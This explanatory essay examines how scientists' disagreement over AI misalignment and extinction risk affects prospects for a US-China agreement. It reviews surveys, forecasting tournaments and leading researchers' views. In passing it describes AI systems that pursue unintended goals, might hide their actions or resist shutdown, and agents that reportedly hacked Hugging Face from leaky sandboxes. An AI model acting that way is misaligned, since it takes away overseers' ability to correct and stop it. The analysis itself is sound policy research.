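# Expert disagreement over AI misalignment risk as a barrier to international cooperation

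## How a dispute among scientists could block an agreement between states

Researchers who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is that a future AI system will escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Some consider this implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction and want governments to agree on limits before that can happen. An effective agreement would have to include the United States and China, which are rivals in AI and much else, and both would have to believe that the risk warrants one. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) write in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that experts differ significantly over what advanced AI will bring, including the risk of extinction, and that this lack of consensus may worsen with time and hinder collective action.

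### Misalignment, loss of control and extinction risk

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. While the coin stayed put, "collect the coin" and "go to that place" produced the same behaviour, so the researchers could not have told from the training results which one the agent had learned.

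A missed coin is harmless, but the worry is that a far more capable system with the same kind of fault, working inside a power grid or a financial network, might hide what it is doing or resist shutdown so that it can carry on. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues focus mainly on severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about all three conditions for this outcome: a system must have the ability to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use that ability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

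Misalignment is the route to loss of control that researchers discuss most, but a person could also instruct a system to undermine its overseers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could cause enough disruption for humans to lose control even if no AI system gains it. Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes human extinction. Many surveys combine extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity in one question, so their figures do not always measure extinction alone.

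Most of the dangers that one great power creates for another, such as an American missile aimed at Beijing, leave the first power better off. An AI system that nobody could stop would threaten both powers, whichever had built it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known scientists to warn of this danger, argued in 2023 that all countries ought to be able to cooperate against it because "we're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) quotes the remark in support of a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

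*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects three practical reasons from the literature to prefer an international agreement to national rules. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably take several countries. Harms from AI cross borders. And without an agreement, a state that fears falling behind may neglect safety. That same fear also makes an agreement hard to reach. When President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026, Xi spoke of keeping its development "always under human control". But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in the ABC News article *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thought that although both governments had an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, strong joint action was very difficult because both also valued AI as a means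 of competing.

Facing the same danger does not by itself lead states to cooperate. A risk is shared, in the sense that matters for an agreement, when several states face it, each believes in it, and each knows that the others believe in it. Hinton's boat metaphor covers only the first condition. The other two depend on what governments believe and what they can learn about each other's beliefs.

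### How governments turn to experts

Political scientists have a well-known account of how governments come to think alike about a technical problem. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, began by noting that many theories of his day assumed states know their own interests, though on technical questions officials often do not. His examples include how to avert nuclear destruction and how to respond to a suspected threat to the invisible ozone layer. In such cases an official needs someone to explain how the process works and what is likely to follow from each course of action, because raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions will not help much.

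Haas called the people who can do this an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, and tests of what counts as knowledge. They also work on a common policy project, presumably because they are convinced it will improve human welfare.

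Expert networks gain influence in steps. A crisis, a failed policy or sometimes an alarming scientific report makes officials see how little they understand, and they turn to specialists. The specialists explain causes and effects, which helps officials see where their country's interests lie and sometimes changes their minds about those interests. National positions then move closer together as officials in one state influence officials in another, or as members of the same network advise several governments at once. Some of the experts also take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem can outlast the crisis. Versions of this process appear in the special issue's studies of nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer. In the ozone case, atmospheric scientists who worked for a company kept to their scientific beliefs even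 though these conflicted with its immediate economic needs.

Haas defined an epistemic community narrowly. In his terms, economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians might be an epistemic community because they agree on causes and on what to do. By the same test, AI researchers as a whole are a profession, and those who fear losing control of AI might be an epistemic community. A government that consulted them would hear quite different views from one that consulted the sceptics.

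Haas wrote that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions, governments have tended to settle issues less on their technical merits than on their political ones. The argument that disagreement blocks cooperation builds on this claim but goes further, because the political considerations Haas describes may favour an agreement.

Agreement among experts does not guarantee cooperation either. Haas cites the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, where the United States and Britain reacted differently to the same evidence, and the negotiations over international commodity arrangements, where experts reached a new consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains and the talks collapsed. He also conceded that nobody had explained how experts persuade a reluctant state to accept findings that conflict with its view of its own interests. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities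 Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the concept had evolved little and that most research was limited to single case studies of groups of scientists. This research therefore gives little basis for predicting how governments will respond when their scientists disagree in public.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that expert disagreement stands in the way of an international agreement on misalignment risk comes down to this:

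1. States restrain themselves only against a risk that they regard as shared.
2. Governments learn about misalignment risk mainly from experts.
3. Those experts disagree openly and widely.
4. Open disagreement keeps governments from regarding the risk as shared, or lets them say that they do not.

Therefore, disagreement blocks cooperation.

Haas made a claim similar to premise 1, that states must reach some consensus on the nature and scope of a problem before they can agree on how to deal with it together. But states also accept limits in exchange for benefits. Ho and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards for national regulation. Many states that are not full members adopt its standards because they see an advantage in it. An AI agreement could likewise offer access to advanced systems or computing power, and a government that signed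 to get computing power would not need to believe that AI could cause extinction. Two governments can also want the same rule for different reasons. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, counts the testing of advanced models before release as the strongest point of agreement among the major powers. The American version, set out in an executive order of June 2026, is voluntary and mainly concerns cybersecurity. Undemanding measures like this one evidently do not require a shared belief that humans could lose control of AI, though a halt to development might.

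Premise 2, that governments learn about the danger mainly from experts, is incomplete. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, which proposes that the leading AI research conference work out what scientists agree on, Rishi Bommasani (2025) acknowledges that governments have made important policy without consulting scientists. Governments also hear from companies, as in September 2026, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. And a government can take expert advice and still reach its own conclusion. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical treaty with a council of experts who judge whether the danger has passed, and notes that a signatory might weigh the contributing risks differently from the council, for instance by caring more about mass unemployment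 than about rogue AI. Even a unanimous council would not remove this difference.

Bengio and colleagues state that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". The doubt about premise 3 concerns what exactly experts disagree about. Many researchers put the chance of extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They and colleagues who find that figure absurd may still want the same tests run on the same models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out points of agreement among researchers across the world on which safety problems need work. Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous, accumulated evidence, which doesn't require AI researchers to agree on everything.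 If an agreement between states needs only the parts that researchers already accept, their disagreement over probabilities matters much less than premise 3 suggests.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and there is some evidence against it. The GCSP article describes loss of control as the most debated of the four extreme risks it lists, yet finds it in national threat assessments. At the September summit the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), while analysts still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was. The channel commits neither side to restraint, so this shows only that disagreement does not prevent the first and easiest step. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in spreading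 the idea of nuclear arms control internationally. That community was a collection of factions with some common ground against their rivals, so experts can apparently be useful to diplomacy while they still disagree with each other.

Disagreement among scientists may do more damage by making governments unsure of each other's beliefs. If Washington comes to believe that misalignment is a danger, it still has to judge whether Beijing believes so too, and it knows that Beijing can find respected scientists who do not. Beijing has the same problem with Washington. Each might then hold back from a limit that it would accept if it were sure that the other also believed in the danger.

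### Causing, excusing and justifying inaction

The "or" in premise 4 separates two kinds of government. One sincerely doubts the danger because its scientists do, while the other has already decided for other reasons and finds the scientists' disagreement convenient. People often treat the two as one, and often add a separate claim about whether waiting is right.

Disagreement among experts causes a government's inaction if the government would have acted had they agreed. This is hard to test, since no country has AI experts who agree. Haas recommended comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and periods before and after it became active. For AI, the nearest available comparison may be between risks. According to GCSP, almost no government disputes that AI could help a terrorist design a pathogen, whereas loss of control is contested. If disagreement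 holds governments back, they should have cooperated more on the first risk than on the second. The protocol that the US Treasury Secretary announced in May 2026 is slight evidence that they have. Under it, Washington and Beijing would keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. But the two rivals give up little by keeping a weapon from a third party and would give up a lot by limiting their own development, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expert disagreement.

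A government that would have refused an agreement anyway can use scientific disagreement as an excuse. Haas observed that leaders may cite technical information to justify a "wait and watch" policy and put off responsibility until the future, when others may have to carry it. ABC News reported Trump saying in September 2026 that "Whoever wins with AI wins". A government whose president thinks this has a reason to reject limits whatever its scientists conclude. A scientific panel that narrowed the disagreement would help a government that was honestly unsure about the risk. It would have less effect on a government that was using the disagreement as an excuse, which could look for another one, though it might make refusal more embarrassing.

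The claim that disagreement justifies inaction is about what governments ought to do, so evidence about their motives cannot settle it. Waiting may be right or wrong whether or not a government's doubts are sincere. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty of deciding when to act an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

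The effect of expert disagreement then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify steps such as a pause in development. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that it is safe. If the burden lies on developers, unresolved disagreement becomes a reason for restraint. Tens of thousands of people took that view in late 2025 when they signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out how such a prohibition might work, concedes that it could last for decades, mean giving up useful AI capabilities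 and open some paths to authoritarian rule.

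## What surveys of AI researchers show about extinction risk

Open letters and interviews show what a few famous scientists think about extinction risk. Surveys are better evidence of how widely the profession disagrees, because they reach thousands of researchers who never speak in public. The survey result newspapers quote most often is a 5% chance of extinction. This is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. It shows the centre of opinion, but not how widely researchers disagree.

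### The survey behind the 5% figure

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the third survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they emailed people at 18,459 working addresses who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. In total, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

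The team split respondents at random into three groups, each with a different version of the extinction question. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which is the loss-of-control risk. The third answered the general question with a limit of 100 years. The team also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst.

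| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| The same, from inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| Extremely bad long-run result, assuming machines outdo humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – |

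The last column gives the width of the range covered by the middle half of the answers. Answers can't be below zero, so a width of 19 points means that the top quarter of respondents gave at least 19%, while half gave 5% or less. On the loss-of-control question, the top quarter gave at least 29%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a chance of 10% or more. Treaty campaigners who write that many researchers put the risk at around 10% are roughly right, though the median is 5% on three of the four questions.

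On the question about long-run results, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so most were not simply believers or deniers. About two-thirds thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

In 2022, AI Impacts had asked a much smaller group two of the extinction questions and got the same medians as in 2023. It ran a fourth survey in 2024, but *FAQ*, Grace's later set of replies to critics, still listed the results as "coming soon". Researchers writing in 2026 compare their findings with those of 2023, so the best-known figures describe what AI researchers thought three years ago.

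### One set of answers, three headlines

Suppose ten researchers answer the extinction question with 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80 per cent. The median is 5 per cent, the mean is 14.3 per cent, and four of the ten answers are 10 per cent or more. One newspaper could report that the typical researcher sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction, another that researchers put it at 14 per cent on average, and another that four in ten see at least a one-in-ten chance. All three reports would be accurate, but they would give readers quite different impressions of what the same ten researchers think.

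The mean depends heavily on the person who said 80. Without that answer, the mean falls to 7, while the median stays at 5. The median would also be 5 if all ten people had answered 5, so a government that hears only the median can't tell whether its advisers agree.

The real answers from 2023 were skewed in the same way as the invented ones. On the general question, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Comparisons between surveys should therefore use the same statistic for both, since using the mean instead of the median can triple the apparent risk.

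### How the wording changes the answer

Respondents who were asked about loss of control, the question that bears most directly on misalignment, gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked the general question gave 5%. The loss-of-control group's mean was also about three points higher. Its estimates should have been no higher than the other group's, because losing control is only one of the ways future AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance between random groups of this size. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

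Grace and colleagues mention a far larger effect from a related study of college graduates. When participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their answer of 5% might mean that they consider the risk negligible.

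Grace doubts that they would. Someone whose real guess was one in a million would naturally type 0 or 1, and many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, which are hard to read as attempts to express a tiny probability. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other small probabilities, gave slightly higher answers than the rest. These are good arguments against the idea that respondents merely rounded up. They are weaker against the possibility that people have no firm number in mind and are influenced by the form of the question. Ruling that out would require running the same experiment on AI researchers.

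Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many came from a "doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The question about long-run results required this assumption, but the three direct questions about extinction did not and had higher means, so the assumption does not seem to have produced the alarming figures.

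Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. This makes it hard to tell what researchers disagree about. Two people who both answer 5% might be thinking of different events, such as an engineered plague and a machine takeover, and two who answer 1% and 30% might differ only over what counts as disempowerment. Grace concedes part of the point. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity's say over its future, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction, though some written comments suggest that the share is low.

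### Who answered and who did not

A response rate of 15% leaves room for a large error. If the other 85% were all certain that the risk is zero, the true median would be zero, even with thousands of replies. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who answered with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored the invitation, had told Scientific American that such surveys tend to attract junior people with fewer emails to deal with. But working in industry, gender and citation count had little connection with how respondents expected advanced AI to turn out, except that women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad.

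A more serious possibility is that people worried about extinction were more likely to reply. The vague invitation was meant to prevent this, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so hardly anyone left on reaching the extinction questions. Grace's best evidence against this bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire out of fear of extinction.

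That makes it unlikely that strongly worried respondents produced the median. They could have had more effect on the mean. About 10% of respondents said the subject particularly interested them, and if that group had answered 60% on average, it would account for 6 of the 16 points in the mean. Grace also accepts that a few people decline to take part on principle. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had not taken part, only 12 explained, and two of those wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

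Some of the suspicion arises because AI Impacts has received funds from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has taken up preventing extinction from AI as a cause. Grace replies that such work finds funding easily, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias if the aim were to please a donor with biased results. Critics can check the published questions and anonymised answers themselves.

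The results also differ by region, which matters for diplomacy. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median estimate of 10%, compared with 5% for North American and European graduates. Graduates of Asian universities were somewhat less likely to reply, so a complete sample might have shown slightly more concern. The Asian figure covers more than China, and many of these respondents may now work in California. Still, the results don't support the idea that fear of extinction is a mainly Western concern.

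Survey results can depend strongly on who chooses to take part. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the gap to the audience's self-selection, changes to the question and AI progress in the two years between the surveys.

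In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. These respondents work on this risk professionally, and the organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people already convinced that it deserves attention. Their median should therefore not be presented as the view of AI researchers.

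The summit's guests disagreed widely, even though they were chosen for their concern about AI risk. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Some of this spread arose because respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad future. Another did not count it as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence.

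### Asking researchers what worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the AI Impacts survey was wrong to ask researchers for probabilities. They say this treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hid the diversity and uncertainty among them. They asked an open question instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, and the team kept 4,260 completed responses for analysis. Among the 3,718 who answered the open question, 3.4% named existential risk.

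O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, counting everyone who started it. Grace puts the rate at 4%, which matches the number of responses the team analysed. Grace also criticises the UCL team for reporting no effort to measure how non-respondents differed. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection, and they offered the survey only in English. Of the respondents who named their country, a quarter worked in the United States and 8% in China, so neither this survey nor the one by AI Impacts is a reliable guide to what Chinese researchers think.

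The UCL result and the 5% median measure different things, so one does not rebut the other. The share of researchers who name extinction as their greatest worry cannot be converted into a probability of extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may be almost certain that fake videos will damage elections, and may name those as the greater worry. Another may think extinction only 1% likely and still name it, because everybody would die. All ten of the invented researchers above could have answered "misinformation", including the one who said 80%, if that person thought extinction too remote from daily work to worry about.

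In the AI Impacts survey, 1,345 of the respondents rated eleven possible problems over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Researchers in the same pool also gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction. Karanam, writing for the UCL team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the team's survey "suggests not". That goes further than the question allows, because naming one worry doesn't mean dismissing the others.

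The 3.4% for extinction is also less of an outlier than it sounds, because no single worry dominated. The most common, malicious use, came to 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. The UCL team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, and "disempowerment" at 1%, although both are close to what AI Impacts asked about. Together with extinction, these categories make up at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into up to three categories and the groups may overlap. Karanam acknowledges that more people worried about control or alignment than about extinction by name.

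The UCL survey does establish that extinction does not dominate researchers' concerns. It also found that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, which fits the AI Impacts finding that most expect good outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. The surveys found similar overall attitudes among researchers, though their authors agree less about each other's methods.

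Researchers disagree about extinction risk partly because they disagree about whether the kind of AI that could cause extinction will ever exist. This is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype.

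### What researchers would want done

An agreement between states might slow AI development or pay for safety research, so researchers' views on those measures matter as well as their estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts asked about both measures. About 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI. After reading a short description of the alignment problem, that an advanced system may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

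When asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% of respondents chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. They were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, roughly as it would under a well-enforced international agreement, so nobody needed to choose "faster" for fear that a rival would get ahead. These answers are also from 2023, and opinion may have changed since. But they suggest that most of the profession would have supported a treaty to fund safety research, and only a minority would have supported one to slow AI.

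### Four months of argument

People might disagree simply because they have not heard each other's reasons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (generalists with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. They then had to explain their reasoning, with incentives to share their best arguments.

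The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and after four months neither group had changed the other's views much. Individual estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37% across the middle 90% of answers, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

Karger and colleagues think the participants' persistent disagreement would be puzzling if they had weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do. They find it easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when nobody will be able to show them wrong for decades. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. That evidence concerns only one side, though the superforecasters proved just as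 hard to persuade. Alternatively, both sides may have reasoned well from different starting assumptions that four months of discussion could not test. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the source of the dispute.

The participants more concerned about AI risk also overestimated how much risk the others saw, even after months of exchanging arguments on a common platform. Whether a danger counts as shared depends partly on each side knowing what the other believes, and officials in Washington and Beijing have much less information about each other's views than these participants had.

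### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the aim is to map the full range of views through repeated forecasts. In the survey's ninth round, between May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, with separate answers for slow and rapid progress.

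| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, are more recent than the AI Impacts survey's well-known 5%, but they don't update it because they measure a different risk. The panel's definition includes a disaster that kills a billion people, which falls short of extinction, and catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon, with no misalignment involved. It excludes a bloodless takeover, which would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey.

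Comparing the two rows is more useful than looking at either number alone. Two experts could agree on how dangerous a given system would be and still give estimates of the risk by 2100 that differ fivefold, because one expects slow progress and the other rapid. That part of the disagreement should shrink as experts see how quickly AI advances, but another part might remain. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists accepted that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

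Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic here, although specialists had been the more worried group in the tournament. The typical member of the public said 35%.

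A separate study also shows that risk estimates depend on which event experts are asked about. Researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT consulted 272 experts from industry, universities, government and elsewhere (University of Queensland, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*, 2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even with pragmatic measures to reduce harm. These risks include inequality and environmental damage, so "catastrophic" covers much besides extinction, and this 5% is not comparable to the AI Impacts 5%.

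The Forecasting Research Institute also corrected its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error in how it presented a question asking the panel to predict other people's judgements.

### Whether AI researchers are experts on this risk

Publishing at a leading AI conference shows that someone can do AI research, but not that they can foresee AI's effects on the world over a century, which also depend on politics, economics and war. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly and that when answers differ this much, only a few can be close to the truth. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also reports that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

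Some doubt that the survey answers express beliefs at all. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the objection that people who state their P(doom), or personal probability of an AI catastrophe, are "just giving you their gut feeling". A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thinks the survey figures mean very little, because researchers will supply a number when asked for one, even without a settled view. The commenter was replying to someone who had found the figures hard to square with how little concern researchers show in public. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents did a careful analysis, and would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk properly.

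Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough but defends them with two narrower arguments. The first is that the survey refutes the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which holds even if every individual number is poor. The second is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of informed people are better than the unstated ones of whoever is in charge. This argument requires AI researchers to be better guessers than the alternatives, and the tournament provides some evidence on that.

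The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

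So the more worried group had the better record on questions about AI, which counts slightly in its favour. But predicting better mathematics scores is different from predicting that people will lose control of AI, and across all participants the institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the problem gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. This difference doesn't show which group is more accurate, because the first group may have learned something by thinking about the problem, or they may have thought about it because they were already afraid. Until the next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, governments have no track record for choosing between the experts who say 1% and those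 who say 30%.

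## The public split among leading scientists and why it persists

A few famous scientists dominate the public argument, while most of the researchers who answer surveys are unknown outside their field. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun does not worry about this "at all". A government would therefore get conflicting advice even if it consulted only the most distinguished scientists.

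### What the best-known scientists believe

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed LeCun for Fortune in autumn 2026. LeCun was unmoved by that year's incidents of AI agents acting on their own, including the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents had done what people asked, inside sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". In 2023 he had put his P(doom) below 1%.

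Even one scientist's opinion of the risk is hard to sum up in a number, and Hinton has given more than one. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) quotes him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. The wording suggests that he would give governments the lower figure but believes something closer to the higher one, though the higher figure had no time limit.

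A scientist can take the risk of extinction seriously without claiming to know how likely it is. Bengio, for example, signed the best-known public warning alongside Hinton. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous", according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question how both sides frame the debate. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but took decades to spread because people and institutions had to change how they worked. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. This differs from LeCun's position because it does not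 treat the risk as zero. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of AI failure than base policy on the arrival of superintelligence.

### The case for severe risk, premise by premise

Bensinger and his co-authors work at or with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Many worried scientists are less certain than that. A more modest version of the argument has four premises:

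1. Developers will build AI agents far more capable than people.
2. Training may give those agents goals that nobody intended.
3. Human oversight may fail to notice or correct this.
4. The failure may be irreversible.

Catastrophe by this route requires all four premises to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If someone gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe is 66%. At 50% for each premise it is 6%, and at 20% it is below 0.2%. Two people who differ moderately on each premise can therefore reach estimates ten or a hundred times apart.

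*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of the two sides' reasoning. It uses several language models to break down what guests of the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into separate premises. One comparison is between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%.

Bensinger and colleagues defend premise 1 with the history of automation. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. If AI's general abilities develop in the same way, they will not stop at the human level. But a Go program can play itself millions of times and always learn who won, and nobody can practise running a government that way. Ten podcast guests argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.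 LeCun expects it to emerge gradually, so engineers can correct each generation's faults before the next arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a brilliant system in a laboratory has little power until organisations let it do consequential work, which they do slowly.

LeCun and Yampolskiy's most important disagreement is about the speed of AI progress. Koçak and colleagues found that if the two agreed on whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, four of their other disagreements would disappear.

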